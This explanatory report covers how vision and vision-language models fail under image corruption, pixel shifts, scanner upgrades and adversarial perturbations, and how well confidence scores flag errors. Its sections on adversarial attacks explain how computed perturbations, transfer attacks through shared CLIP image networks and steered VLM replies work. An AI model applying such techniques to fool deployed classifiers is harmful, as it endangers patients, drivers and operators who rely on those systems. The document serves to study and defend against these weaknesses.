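The reason may be how each change affects neighbouring pixels. Take four pixels in a row with the values 100, 100, 200 and 200, which form one edge in the middle. Darkening them to a tenth of their brightness gives 10, 10, 20 and 20. The edge is in the same place, and its right side is still twice as bright as its left. Glass blur moves pixels around within a small area and might turn the row into 100, 200, 100 and 200. The average brightness is the same, but there are now three edges instead of one. A person looking from a normal distance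 sees a slightly rough outline.

Saxena and colleagues suggest a related explanation. The image networks in most VLMs cut a picture into small square patches and convert each patch into a list of numbers. Warping and glass blur rearrange the contents of the patches, so the numbers no longer match the patterns the network learned in training. Darkening and compression leave the contents of each patch in place. This is a hypothesis that the researchers did not test by looking inside the models.

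An image's appearance is a poor guide to lost accuracy mainly when someone compares different types of corruption, such as a dark picture with a slightly distorted one. It is a better guide within a single type. On MMBench, the rank correlation between a corruption's strength and the loss of accuracy was 0.71, where 1 would mean that a stronger version always lowers accuracy more. In 30% of cases, a stronger version lowered accuracy less than a weaker one, but some of these reversals are probably due to chance, since a difference of one question is enough to produce one.

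The models lost the most on mild glass blur and the least on severe glass blur. The Qwen models lost 7.0, 5.6 and 4.1 points, in order from mild to severe. The severe version uses more blur, and if the program moves the pixels by the same distance each time, the extra blur would smooth over some of the disorder. The "mild" version may then be the most disordered of the three, and its label would partly explain the mismatch between severity and difficulty.

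### Compressed models

Phones, cameras and robots often run models that engineers have shrunk to save memory. One method, quantisation, stores each of the model's weights in fewer bits. A weight stored in 16 bits can take about 65,000 different values, while one stored in 4 bits can take only 16.

*Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (Erol, 2026) compared a Qwen model with about 7 billion 4-bit weights to SmolVLM2, which has 500 million 16-bit weights. Erol selected 100 images on which both models had been right, blurred them moderately and tested the models again. Each model got three wrong. With so few images, the true loss could be from 0 to 7 percentage points, so the test can't show whether one model copes with blur better than the other.

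Erol then ran the Qwen model in 16 bits on the same images. It got 97 right both before and after the blur, and he took the difference of three points as a sign that quantisation makes a model more sensitive to blur. The comparison is not quite fair, though, because he had chosen 100 images that the 4-bit version got right, so its score could only fall. The 16-bit version started with three wrong answers, and blur could have corrected some of those while making other answers wrong.

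The models also ran on a powerful desktop graphics card, and the tests didn't measure the effect of the cheap lenses and sensors in small devices, which might matter more than the compression. On clean images, SmolVLM2 answered 47.8% of 2,000 questions correctly and the 4-bit Qwen model answered 55.6%. The gap was much larger when Erol picked an object that was in the picture and asked whether it was true that the object was not shown. On 100 photographs from one collection, the Qwen model correctly answered "no" for 86 and SmolVLM2 for none.

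### Moving the picture by one pixel

A very slight camera movement may shift the whole picture by one pixel, which no one would notice. Hendrycks and Dietterich included such shifts in a second test, ImageNet-P, in which a photograph slides across the frame one pixel at a time. They counted how often the predicted label changed from one frame to the next and found that the networks of the time were surprisingly unstable.

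*Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?* (2018) found that a fixed change invisible to people fooled networks 30% of the time. Shifting a pattern by one pixel could greatly change the networks' outputs. Some of the tests shrank each photograph and placed it inside a larger frame, a format absent from the networks' training data, so they may overstate how unstable the networks are on ordinary photographs.

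The effect comes partly from the way networks shrink an image as they process it. To save computation, many of them repeatedly throw away every second value in each direction, which engineers call downsampling. A row of eight pixels shows what can go wrong:

1. The row is dark on the left and bright on the right: 10, 10, 10, 10, 200, 200, 200, 200.
2. One layer of the network looks for edges by subtracting from each pixel the value of its left neighbour. The result is 0, 0, 0, 0, 190, 0, 0, 0, with the edge at the fifth position.
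3. The network keeps the first, third, fifth and seventh values, which are 0, 0, 190, 0. The edge is still there.
4. Now the camera moves slightly and the edge falls one pixel further to the right. The edge layer gives 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 190, 0, 0.
5. The network again keeps the first, third, fifth and seventh values. This time they are 0, 0, 0, 0, and the edge has disappeared.

With a shift of two pixels, the edge survives this step but can disappear in the next one:

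| Position of the edge | After keeping every second value | After doing so again |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel 5 | 0, 0, 190, 0 | 0, 190 |
| Pixel 6 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Pixel 7 | 0, 0, 0, 190 | 0, 0 |

After two rounds of halving the resolution, only shifts by a multiple of four pixels are sure to give the same values in a new place. Many classifiers use five rounds, which turn a picture 224 pixels wide into a grid 7 values wide, so the shift must be a multiple of 32 pixels to guarantee this.

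Real networks apply many overlapping filters at each position, so an edge rarely disappears completely. But many features change a little, and so do the class scores that the last layer computes from them. If "cup" scored 5.1 and "bowl" 5.0 before the shift, a small change can reverse their order. Networks that cut the picture into patches have a similar weakness, because a one-pixel shift moves a column of pixels from each patch into the next.

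Engineers can reduce the effect by blurring the values slightly before they discard any. If each value becomes half of itself plus a quarter of each neighbour, an edge at pixel 5 gives 0, 0, 95, 0 after downsampling, and an edge at pixel 6 gives 0, 0, 47.5, 47.5. The values still differ, but both rows add up to 95, so a later layer that averages over the row computes the same average in both cases.

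Larger training sets and changes of this kind have not solved the problem. In *Lost in Translation*, Shifman and Weiss (2024) found that a one-pixel shift significantly changed the features of about 40% of test images in leading models, including a version of CLIP trained on about two billion image-text pairs. A change in features doesn't always change the label, so the share of new errors is probably lower than 40%.

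Shifman and Weiss also tested networks designed to withstand shifts. The designers had assumed cyclic shifts, in which pixels that leave the picture on one side reappear on the other. When a real camera moves, those pixels are lost and a new strip of the scene appears. With realistic one-pixel shifts, Shifman and Weiss could still fool these networks 11% of the time. Their own method reduced the figure for leading models to below 5%, but lowered classification accuracy by about 1%.

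### Resizing, compression and phones

Most photographs have to be shrunk before a model can process them, since a phone picture may be 4,000 pixels wide and a classifier may accept only 224. There are several legitimate ways to do this, and they can give different results. For example, if four pixels with the values 10, 200, 10 and 10 have to become one, a routine that picks one of the four returns either 10 or 200, and a routine that takes the average returns 57.5.

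A model trained with one image-processing routine can receive slightly different pixel values after someone updates the software around it. In the *SysNoise* tests, a similar mismatch between the libraries that open image files lowered accuracy.

Phone models also produce different images because their lenses, sensors and processing software differ. Even a single phone can take two near-identical pictures that a classifier labels differently, as with the water bottle that Cidon and colleagues described. Sensitivity to tiny shifts may explain some such cases, although sensor noise also varies between photographs.

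Compression has a small effect on average accuracy. Saxena and colleagues saved images as JPEG files at a quality of 20 out of 100, which produces visible blocks. The Qwen and InternVL models lost only 0.3 and 0.6 points of accuracy. But a nearly unchanged average can hide changes to individual answers. Strong compression turned 4.3% of Gemma's answers from right to wrong. Across all the mild corruptions on MMBench, an average of 1.8% of answers changed from right to wrong and 1.1% from wrong to right, so accuracy fell by only 0.7 points.

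These changes nearly cancel out in a month's count of correct answers. But only one image may matter to a patient or a driver, and a different phone or file format could determine whether the model gets it right.

### What these tests leave out

Corruption tests measure how much a given kind of image damage lowers a model's accuracy, but not how often the model fails in use, which also depends on how often the damage occurs. If 5% of a camera's pictures have a distortion that lowers accuracy by 8 points, accuracy across all its pictures falls by 0.4 points. A 25-point loss from severe warping doesn't matter if such warping never occurs. Hendrycks and Dietterich included real-world frequency in their formal definition of corruption robustness, but the ImageNet-C score gives all 15 corruptions the same weight.

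The tests also apply one corruption at a time. A picture from a moving car on a winter evening may be dark, blurred, partly obscured by dirt on the lens and compressed for transmission. The combined loss may not equal the sum of the separate losses. For example, noise that has little effect on a model's output for a bright picture could hide most of the remaining contrast in a dark one.

The measured loss also depends on which questions are used. In *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models*, Sui, Li and colleagues (2025) ran three small models on 4,000 questions with corrupted images. They kept 849 questions, favouring those on which the models' answers changed most with the strength of the corruption. They then tested 13 vision-language models on these, using 19 corruptions at five strengths. On average, 23% of the answers that had been right on clean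 images became wrong, and 10% of the wrong ones became right.

The 23% is too high to use as a forecast, because Sui and colleagues chose the questions for their sensitivity. They say that their test does not estimate how common such failures are. The test is more useful for comparing models. Qwen2.5-VL had the highest accuracy on clean images (66.7%) and lost the most to corruption, 11.5 points. Falcon2 started at 44.1% and lost only 4.0 points. Qwen2.5-VL was still about 15 points more accurate on corrupted images, so a buyer who chose the model with the smallest loss would have got the less accurate one. The study also found that corruption can weaken a model's confidence in an answer that stays correct, which accuracy does not measure.

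### A software upgrade in breast screening

Records from working equipment can show what happens outside such tests. In the Grampian region of Scotland, researchers ran a commercial AI program called Mia on mammograms (X-ray images of the breast) from 55,916 screening visits between 2016 and 2019. They used stored images, so the program's output did not affect any patient.

Mia gives each set of images a score between 0 and 1, and a score above a fixed threshold means the woman should be recalled for more tests. At the threshold of 0.1117 set by Mia's manufacturer, Mia would have recalled 47.7% of the women, while the screening service had recalled 5.0%. Some of Mia's training images came from machines made by the same company as this one, but no one had evaluated Mia on this particular machine.

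Mia could still distinguish women with cancer from women without it. Given one woman from each group, chosen at random, it would have given the one with cancer the higher score about 95% of the time. But its scores were too high overall for the original threshold, so the manufacturer calculated a new one, 0.2938, from a sample of the local images.

The new threshold exposed a second problem. The researchers plotted the recall rate by month and found that it jumped on a different date for each of four machines. The image metadata showed that each jump coincided with an upgrade of that machine's software from version 1.7 to 1.8. Nobody had changed Mia itself during this period.

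| | Before the upgrade | After the upgrade |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly recall rate, Mia | 8.3% to 13.2% | 23.8% to 38.6% |
| Monthly recall rate, first human reader | 3.8% to 6.9% | 2.5% to 7.9% |

A coincidence is very unlikely because the four machines were upgraded on four different dates. Human readers looked at the same images, and the share of women they recalled hardly changed after the upgrades.

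The researchers solved the problem with two thresholds, 0.2712 for images taken before the upgrade and 0.4319 for images taken after it. On the visits that the manufacturer had not used to set the thresholds, Mia would have recalled 13.0% of the women and found 277 of 303 cancers. The first human reader recalled 5.4% and found 261.

This error was easy to notice once someone looked at the monthly figures, because a clinic can't recall a third of its patients without running out of appointments. An upgrade that lowered the scores would have been harder to detect. Mia would have recalled fewer women, which can look like an improvement, and some of the missed cancers would have been found only months or years later.

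Google's mammography system has since needed a similar correction. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that the system found more cancers than the first human reader on 115,973 stored mammograms from five British screening services. When the researchers then ran it at 12 sites on 9,266 new cases, without letting it influence care, they found a distribution shift and had to recalibrate the threshold.

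## How can a change too small to see alter the answer?

An image contains so many pixel values that changing each one slightly in the most harmful direction can add up to a large change in a vision model's scores. On one collection of small test photographs, such changes reduce an ordinarily trained classifier's accuracy from about 95% to zero. Engineers can train a model to resist them, but the model then usually makes more mistakes on unaltered images.

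### How small is small?

Researchers usually define an adversarial perturbation by a limit on how much any pixel value may change, written as a fraction of the range from black to white. A limit of 1/255 allows one step on the scale from 0 to 255, the smallest change that an ordinary image file can store. A limit of 8/255 allows a change of about 3% of the range in either direction, so a value of 120 can become any value from 112 to 128.

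A one-step change is practically invisible on a screen. Eight steps may show up as faint speckle in a smooth area like a clear sky, but *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) treats two images this close as visually identical. The limit applies to each value separately, so all the values in the image can change at once.

Szegedy and colleagues discovered the effect in 2013 while looking for the smallest change that would make a network give a wrong label of their choice. They found one for every image they tried. AlexNet labelled a series of altered photographs "ostrich", although the typical change was less than two steps per pixel value.

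Random changes did far less damage than computed ones. A network still classified 51% of handwritten digits correctly under random noise so strong that people could hardly read the digits. Computed changes about one sixteenth as large reduced accuracy to 0%.

### Many small steps in the same direction

Goodfellow and colleagues explained this difference in 2014 using the simplest kind of model, in which a score is a weighted sum of the pixel values. Raising a value with a positive weight raises the score, and so does lowering a value with a negative weight. Someone who knows the signs of the weights can therefore adjust every value so that all the changes move the score in the same direction.

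A 224 by 224 colour image has three values per pixel, or 150,528 in total. Suppose the values run from 0 for black to 1 for white, every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01, and each image value changes by 1/255.

- One value changes the score by 0.01 × 1/255, or about 0.00004.
- If every step matches the sign of its weight, the score changes by 150,528 × 0.01 × 1/255, or about 5.9.
- If each step goes up or down at random, about half of them raise the score and half lower it, so they mostly cancel out. The typical change is the effect of one step times the square root of 150,528 (about 388), or about 0.015.

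Matched steps therefore move the score 388 times as far as random ones, although no single value changes by more. The square root appears for the same reason in coin tosses, where 100 tosses typically give about ten more of one side than the other.

In the example at the start, "pedestrian" scored 6 and "cyclist" scored 2, a gap of 4. If the weights describe this gap, random steps leave it at about 4, but matched steps can reduce it to −1.9, which changes the model's answer to "cyclist".

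The effect depends on the size of the image as well as on the limit:

| Image size | Limit | Change from matched steps | Typical change from random steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 × 32 (3,072 values) | 1/255 | 0.12 | 0.002 |
| 32 × 32 | 8/255 | 0.96 | 0.017 |
| 224 × 224 (150,528 values) | 1/255 | 5.9 | 0.015 |
| 224 × 224 | 8/255 | 47.2 | 0.12 |

The table assumes that the weights stay at 0.01 in the larger image. If they shrank in proportion to the number of values, the matched steps would have the same total effect at both sizes.

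Goodfellow and colleagues argued that real networks, though they have many layers and do more than add, behave almost like sums, because designers prefer parts that are easy to train. One common part passes on positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero, so its output follows a straight line on either side of zero.

Goodfellow and colleagues tested the idea by working out which direction to move each pixel value to increase the network's error, then moving all the values at once. On an ImageNet photograph, a change the size of the smallest step in an image file changed the label given by GoogLeNet, a leading classifier of the time. They also tested a simple model that really is a sum. Its error rate at telling handwritten 3s from 7s rose from 1.6% to 99%, though here each value moved by a quarter of the range.

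Later measurements count against the strict version of this explanation. A network made of such parts behaves exactly like a sum only within a small region of similar images, and the next region has a different sum. If the explanation were strictly true, an image and its altered copy would lie in the same region. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that they lie in different regions, and that a path towards the altered copy crosses significantly more boundaries between regions than a path in a random direction.

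The paper concludes that this disproves the explanation's basic assumption. A weaker version may still hold, because small effects can accumulate across boundaries if the sums on either side are similar. The success of the one-step test suggests that these sums are often similar.

Addition also can't explain why training produces weights that respond to invisible changes in the first place.

### Real patterns that people don't see

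Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) proposed in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that these weights respond to real patterns in photographs. For example, a texture too faint for people to see might be slightly more common in photographs of cats than of dogs. A network can learn to rely on this texture just as it relies on the grass around a cow. The pattern is fragile because a very small change can add it to a picture of a dog.

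Ilyas and colleagues call a pattern useful if it tends to go with the correct label. A useful pattern is robust if it still does so after the worst change within the limit, and non-robust if such a change can break or reverse the link. The shape of a dog's head is robust, but the faint texture is not.

They tested the idea on CIFAR-10, a collection of 32 by 32 pixel photographs in ten classes:

1. They took a training photograph, for example of a dog, and picked a wrong class, such as "cat".
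2. They changed the pixel values slightly so that an ordinary network labelled the photograph "cat".
3. They changed the label to "cat" as well. To a person, the result was a photograph of a dog with the wrong label.
4. They did this to the whole training set and trained a new network on nothing else.
5. They tested the new network on ordinary photographs with correct labels.

If the changes were meaningless noise, the new network should have learned nothing useful. It did much better than the 10% expected from guessing:

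| Training images | Accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs | Accuracy on a simplified version of ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered photographs, wrong class chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered photographs, each class always given the same wrong label | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The last row is the strongest evidence. In that row, all the dogs might be labeled "cat", so a network that learned from visible shapes would call real dogs cats and get nearly everything wrong. It could only do well by learning the invisible patterns that the changes added. In the row above, a small part of the accuracy may come from visible features, because the changes can contain slight traces of them.

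In a second experiment, Ilyas and colleagues rebuilt the training images so that they mainly contained patterns used by a network that resists adversarial changes. A new network trained on these images in the ordinary way also became fairly resistant. Susceptibility therefore depends partly on the training images, not only on the network's design or training method.

Fragile patterns could also explain why changes computed for one model often fool another. Two networks trained on similar photographs will probably learn some of the same patterns. Ilyas and colleagues trained five types of network on the altered photographs. The types that learned most from these photographs were also fooled most often by the original network's adversarial images.

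This explanation is incomplete too, because the theory of fragile patterns does not predict some adversarial changes. Ilyas and colleagues mention that another researcher had constructed changes that did not carry over to other models and that a new network could not learn anything from. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such cases "adversarial bugs" and describes them as blind spots of one set of weights.

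The two explanations are compatible. Fragile patterns explain why the model has its weights, and with those weights, thousands of tiny changes can add up to outweigh a shape that anyone can see.

### Training on the worst case

The main defence is adversarial training, in which engineers train a model on altered images as well as, or instead of, ordinary ones. For each batch of training images, the program does two things:

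1. It searches for the change within the limit that most increases the model's error on each image.
2. It adjusts the weights to reduce the error on the altered images, which keep their correct labels.

The search starts again with every batch because the most harmful changes depend on the current weights. The program looks for the weights θ that minimise the average of max L(x + δ, y; θ), where L is the error, x an image, y its label and δ the change. The maximum covers every δ whose entries all stay within the limit.

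In an early version of this method, Goodfellow and colleagues reduced a digit network's error rate on adversarial images from 89.4% to 17.9%. Networks trained on digits with random noise of the same size still misclassified 86.2% or 90.4% of adversarial images, depending on the type of noise. This fits the arithmetic above, since random steps barely move the score and so give the network little to learn from.

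The early result held only for a quick attack that changes all the pixel values once. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) introduced the modern method, which trains against a more thorough search. A ten-step search adds about ten rounds of calculation for each training image before the model learns anything from it. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) identifies this extra computation as the reason the method has been hard to apply to large models and datasets.

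Researchers measure the result as robust accuracy, the share of test images that a model still gets right after an attack has searched for a harmful change within the limit. RobustBench, a public ranking of defended models, tests them with a standard set of four attacks and lowers a model's score if someone finds a better attack. The results for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, were as follows in April 2026, with a limit of 8/255:

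| Model | Accuracy on unaltered images | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary training | 94.78% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10, the model from *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| CIFAR-10, best model | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-100, best model | 75.22% | 42.66% |

The best CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench, from 2024, was trained with 300 million additional synthetic images. An attacker can still turn one in five of its answers from right to wrong by slightly altering the images. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the best model classifies fewer than half of the altered images correctly.

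A model's robust accuracy also applies only to the kind of change the test allows. Athalye and colleagues note that training against one limit protects a model only partly when an attacker measures the size of a change differently, for example by allowing large changes to a few pixels.

### The price on ordinary images

Papers on adversarial training usually report a model's accuracy on unaltered images but not the accuracy it would have had with ordinary training. Bunzel (2026) made this comparison in *VanillaBench* for 186 models from RobustBench. On ImageNet, 30 defended models averaged 73.1% on unaltered images and 46.7% under attacks that could change each pixel by at most 4/255. Their accuracy on unaltered images was, on average, 8.5 points lower than that of ordinarily trained networks with the same design.

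On CIFAR-10, the average drop was 7.6 points at a limit of 8/255. On CIFAR-100, it was 17.5 points, or 14.0 for only the ten models for which Bunzel found an exact match.

For ImageNet, the true loss of accuracy may be larger, because Bunzel took the ordinary networks' accuracy from an older training recipe when a better one was available for the same designs. The loss also varied widely between models. One defended ImageNet model was 20.5 points less accurate than its ordinary counterpart, while another was 0.4 points more accurate.

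The theory of fragile patterns predicts that making a model robust will reduce its accuracy, because the model stops using invisible patterns that help to classify ordinary photographs. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, proved that this conflict between robustness and accuracy is unavoidable in a simple artificial task. But Ilyas and colleagues describe a very similar task in which one classifier is perfectly accurate and perfectly robust, although ordinary training fails to find it. So the conflict isn't a general law, and nobody knows how much of the accuracy loss on real photographs is avoidable.

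### Defences that only stopped the test

Most attacks on a neural network use its gradient, which shows how the error would change if each pixel value went up or down slightly. A defence can appear to work because it hides the gradient, even though the model is as easy to fool as before.

Suppose, for example, that a program rounds every pixel value to the nearest multiple of 10 before the model receives it. Raising a value from 121 to 122 then has no effect, because both become 120, so the gradient is zero and doesn't show the attack which way to change the pixel. But raising the value from 124 to 126 changes the rounded value from 120 to 130, which may still change the model's answer, so a harmful change can exist even when the gradient doesn't reveal it.

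Athalye and colleagues call this obfuscated gradients. They examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, all of which claimed to withstand an attacker with full knowledge of the model. Seven relied on hidden gradients. Attacks that estimated those gradients completely defeated six of the seven and partly defeated the other. Four of the seven defences, when used on their own, had 0% accuracy under these attacks, while an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model kept 47%.

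RobustBench lists four later defences, from 2019 and 2020, that also failed, with robust accuracies between 0% and 1.35%. All four classify about 89 to 94% of unaltered images correctly, so a buyer could not detect the problem with ordinary tests.

Even a standard set of attacks can overestimate a model's robustness. One CIFAR-10 model scored 71.28% on RobustBench's four attacks but only 64.20% when researchers also tried images altered to fool a related model. Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper limit, since harmful changes may exist that the attacks didn't find.

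One of the checks Athalye and colleagues suggest for this problem is to remove the limit on the size of the change. An attacker who can turn the image into anything should always succeed, so an attack that still fails must be a poor one.

### Vision-language models

Recent tests suggest that vision-language models inherit this weakness from the networks that process their images. Many of these tests use LLaVA, an open model that connects CLIP's image network to a language model. *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model* (2026) found that when pixel changes were limited to 8/255, the standard version "almost completely fails" at describing images and answering questions about them.

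Besides changing a label, an attacker can use a perturbation to make such a model describe things that aren't there or to steer its reply, while the text remains fluent and plausible (Malik, Naseer and Khan, 2026, *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*).

Most defences replace only the image network with an adversarially trained one, which is kept similar to CLIP so that the language model can still use its output. Malik and colleagues dropped this restriction. They used image networks trained on a large scale with adversarial images and captions, then trained the whole system to work with them. Under strong attacks, the system's answer accuracy was 11.7% higher on average than with the usual replacement. Its captions gained 28 points on CIDEr, which scores captions by comparing them with ones people wrote.

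They also found that applying adversarial training directly to a LLaVA model with an ordinary image network made the model worse on both altered and unaltered images.

Another defence, which needed much less computation, applied strong random transformations to each image before the model received it. This raised accuracy under attack from near zero to about the level of the robust models. However, Malik and colleagues assumed that the attacker knew everything about the model except that these transformations would take place. Athalye and colleagues had defeated defences of this type by searching for changes that work across many random versions of an image. The result is therefore encouraging only for operators who can keep the transformations secret.

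*Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) found a less complete failure when it attacked a larger LLaVA model, using 500 questions about images. The model got 87.4% right on unaltered images, and its accuracy fell by 36.0 points at the largest limit, 255/255. But that limit allows every pixel to take any value, so the attacker could have replaced the photograph with a different one. By the check Athalye and colleagues recommend, the attack was probably too weak to show how robust the model is.

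These results come from fairly small open models, whose weights anyone can download. They are weak evidence about the largest commercial VLMs, and outside researchers can't run the same tests on those models.

### What an attacker needs

Most of the attacks behind these figures assume someone who knows the model's weights and can change the exact numbers it receives. Both assumptions are unrealistic in many settings.

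Changing pixel values is easy when strangers supply the images, as when a website filters uploaded pictures or an insurer accepts photographs of damage. It is much harder when the images come from the operator's own camera or scanner, because an attacker would have to break into the system. Someone who can do that could also swap two patients' scans or edit the model's output, but an invisible change has the advantage that the image still looks right to anyone who checks it.

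Without such access, an attacker has to change the scene in front of the camera. Changes of one or eight steps are unlikely to survive printing, varying light and camera noise, so attackers who work in the physical world tend to use visible adversarial patches instead. Ordinary processing may also remove some of the effect of a digital change. Random transformations succeeded in tests by Malik and colleagues, which suggests this is possible, although those transformations were strong.

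Not knowing the model is less of an obstacle for attackers, because adversarial changes can transfer from one model to another. Gupta and Passerone describe attackers who don't know a model's design but train a substitute on similar data and use it to compute changes that they then apply to the real target. Others send many images to the target model and learn from its answers. Keeping the model's weights secret doesn't prevent either kind of attack.

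Transfer is less reliable than a direct attack. In tests by Szegedy and colleagues, images that always fooled one digit-recognition network fooled a slightly larger one only 6.6% of the time, while images that always fooled the larger network fooled the smaller one 20.3% of the time. Some errors carried over even between networks trained on separate images. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* found that larger networks and stronger adversarial training both improve resistance to transferred changes.

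VLMs may be more vulnerable to transferred attacks than these old results suggest, because many of them use the same public image networks. An attacker who knows nothing about the language model may still have an exact copy of the part that processes the picture. Malik and colleagues found that the harm comes mainly through that part. Gupta and Passerone report a study in which attacks developed on public CLIP models, used as substitutes, often made other large VLMs give the response the attacker had chosen.

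All the attacks in these studies were experiments by researchers, so they show that such attacks are possible but not how often they happen. Real attacks would also be hard to count, because the image looks normal and the wrong answer looks like any other error. A victim might have nothing to report.

Whether an operator should use adversarial training depends heavily on how often attacks occur. The 30 ImageNet models in Bunzel's comparison lose 8.5 points of accuracy on unaltered images and keep 46.7% accuracy under attack. If an ordinary model gets every attacked image wrong, the defended model makes fewer errors overall only when attackers alter more than about 15% of the images (8.5 divided by 8.5 + 46.7). Few operators are likely to face attacks on that scale. However, the calculation counts all errors equally, and a wrong answer may do the most harm on an image that someone took the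 trouble to alter.

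## Does the model's own confidence reveal its errors?

A vision model's confidence reveals some of its errors, but many wrong answers have high confidence. Confidence also usually becomes less reliable as a sign of errors when the images change. In a benchmark on medical images, none of the nine confidence-scoring methods tested reliably prevented silent failures. Newer image classifiers tend to be better calibrated than older ones, but good calibration alone isn't enough for an operator to identify which answers are wrong.

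### Two ways to grade confidence

Confidence can be right on average, and it can be lower for wrong answers than for right ones. A model may have one of these properties without the other. Suppose a model labels ten images and gets seven right:

| Confidence | 98% | 96% | 94% | 92% | 90% | 70% | 65% | 60% | 55% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | right | right | wrong | right | right | right | wrong | right | wrong | right |

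Expected calibration error (ECE) measures whether confidence is right on average. Engineers sort the images into groups by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. With two groups of five, the calculation is:

1. The five most confident answers have an average confidence of 94% and an accuracy of 80%, a gap of 14 points.
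2. The other five have an average confidence of 60% and an accuracy of 60%, so there is no gap.
3. Each group contains half the images, so the ECE is 0.5 × 14 + 0.5 × 0 = 7 points.

The expected calibration error (ECE) depends on how the images are grouped. If every image had its own group, the gap between confidence and accuracy would be 2 points for the right answer at 98% and 94 points for the wrong answer at 94%. The ECE would then be 35.8 points. A reliable estimate needs many images in each group.

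AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. If every right answer is paired with every wrong one, AUROC is the share of pairs in which the right answer has the higher confidence, with ties counted as half. Seven right and three wrong answers make 21 pairs. Two right answers have higher confidence than the wrong answer at 94% confidence, five have higher confidence than the one at 65%, and six have higher confidence than the one at 55%. The AUROC is 13/21, or 62%. Random confidence scores would give about 50%, and a perfect ranking would give 100%.

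If the model had given all ten images 70% confidence, its ECE would be zero, because 70% of its answers are right. Its AUROC would be only 50%, because every right answer would tie with every wrong one. Giving every right answer a slightly higher score than every wrong one would raise the AUROC to 100%, even if the scores were poorly calibrated. An operator can use calibration to help estimate how many errors to expect, and ranking to help decide which images a person should check.

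### High confidence on unfamiliar images

A network can be very confident about an input that looks nothing like its training images. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved this for a large class of networks. ReLUs are the network parts, mentioned earlier, that replace negative numbers with zero and make a network behave like a simple sum within each region of similar inputs. The proof works as follows:

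1. Take almost any input and multiply all its values by a larger and larger factor.
2. The network has a limited number of regions, so beyond some point the input stays in the same region.
3. In that region, the score of each class follows a straight line as the factor grows.
4. Unless two classes have lines with exactly the same slope, the gap between the top class and the others grows without limit, and softmax turns this into a confidence close to 100%.

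For example, suppose each unit of the factor adds 3 to the score for "pedestrian", 2 to "cyclist" and 1 to "signpost". If the scores start at zero, the confidence in "pedestrian" rises from 66.5% at a factor of 1 to 86.7% at 2 and 99.3% at 5, although the input has not become any more like a pedestrian.

Temperature scaling, a common remedy for overconfidence recommended by Guo and colleagues, doesn't solve this problem. Engineers divide all of a model's scores by one number, the temperature, before applying softmax, and choose the temperature that best fits a set of labelled images. At a temperature of 2, the scores 6, 2 and 1 become 3, 1 and 0.5, and the top confidence falls from 97.6% to 82.1%. In the example above, a temperature of 2 only delays the rise, since confidence still reaches 99.3%, at a factor of 10 instead of 5. Rejecting low-confidence answers doesn't catch these answers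 either, because their confidence is high.

The problem comes from the networks' design. Hein and colleagues showed that another type of network, whose scores depend on how close an input is to the training examples, gives all classes nearly equal confidence when the input is far from all of those examples.

The theorem doesn't directly apply to images, because pixel values have a fixed range, so Hein and colleagues also ran experiments. They scaled up the pixel values of random-noise images until a network trained on CIFAR-10 was 99.9% confident, then cut the values back to the valid range. The network was still more than 95% confident on 99.9% of these images.

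The network was also too confident about real photographs, not only about images that no camera produces. Its average confidence was 94.9% on CIFAR-10 test images and 80.0% on photographs of house numbers, which belonged to none of the classes it could choose from. A confidence threshold that accepted 95% of the CIFAR-10 images would also have accepted 78% of the house numbers.

Hein and colleagues then trained networks to give equal confidence to all classes on noise images, including noise altered to raise the network's confidence. Average confidence on images of house numbers fell to 26.3%, and accuracy on the ten classes did not drop. But on photographs from CIFAR-100, which show other animals and objects, average confidence was 76.4% with and without the extra training. The method lowered confidence on images that looked very different from the training photographs, but not on ordinary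 photographs of unfamiliar things.

Most shifts operators encounter are less extreme than noise or images of house numbers. In these cases, a model may be confident because the image contains a feature it has learned to associate with a class, such as the sand around the cow on the beach.

### Calibration when the images change

Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, made what they believed was the first rigorous large-scale comparison of confidence methods under distribution shift. For ImageNet, they trained ResNet-50 networks and tested them on photographs with 16 types of corruption, each at five strengths. They compared an ordinary network with several methods meant to improve its confidence estimates, including temperature scaling and an ensemble, which averages the outputs of separately trained networks.

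| ECE on corrupted ImageNet photographs, in points | Ordinary network | With temperature scaling | Ensemble of ten networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median of the 80 versions | 10.2 | 7.2 | 3.2 |
| Level exceeded by a quarter of the versions | 16.4 | 12.9 | 5.3 |

Temperature scaling worked well on clean and slightly altered images, but its calibration error grew considerably as the corruptions became stronger. The method uses one temperature for every image, so a temperature chosen on clear photographs can't account for the extra errors the model makes in fog.

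Ensembles did better, probably because separately trained networks often classify unfamiliar images differently. Suppose three of five networks label an image "pedestrian" with 97.6% confidence, and the other two label it "signpost" with the same confidence and give "pedestrian" 0.7%. The average confidence in "pedestrian" is 58.8%, which is low enough to suggest a problem. But if all five networks rely on the same misleading feature, the average stays high.

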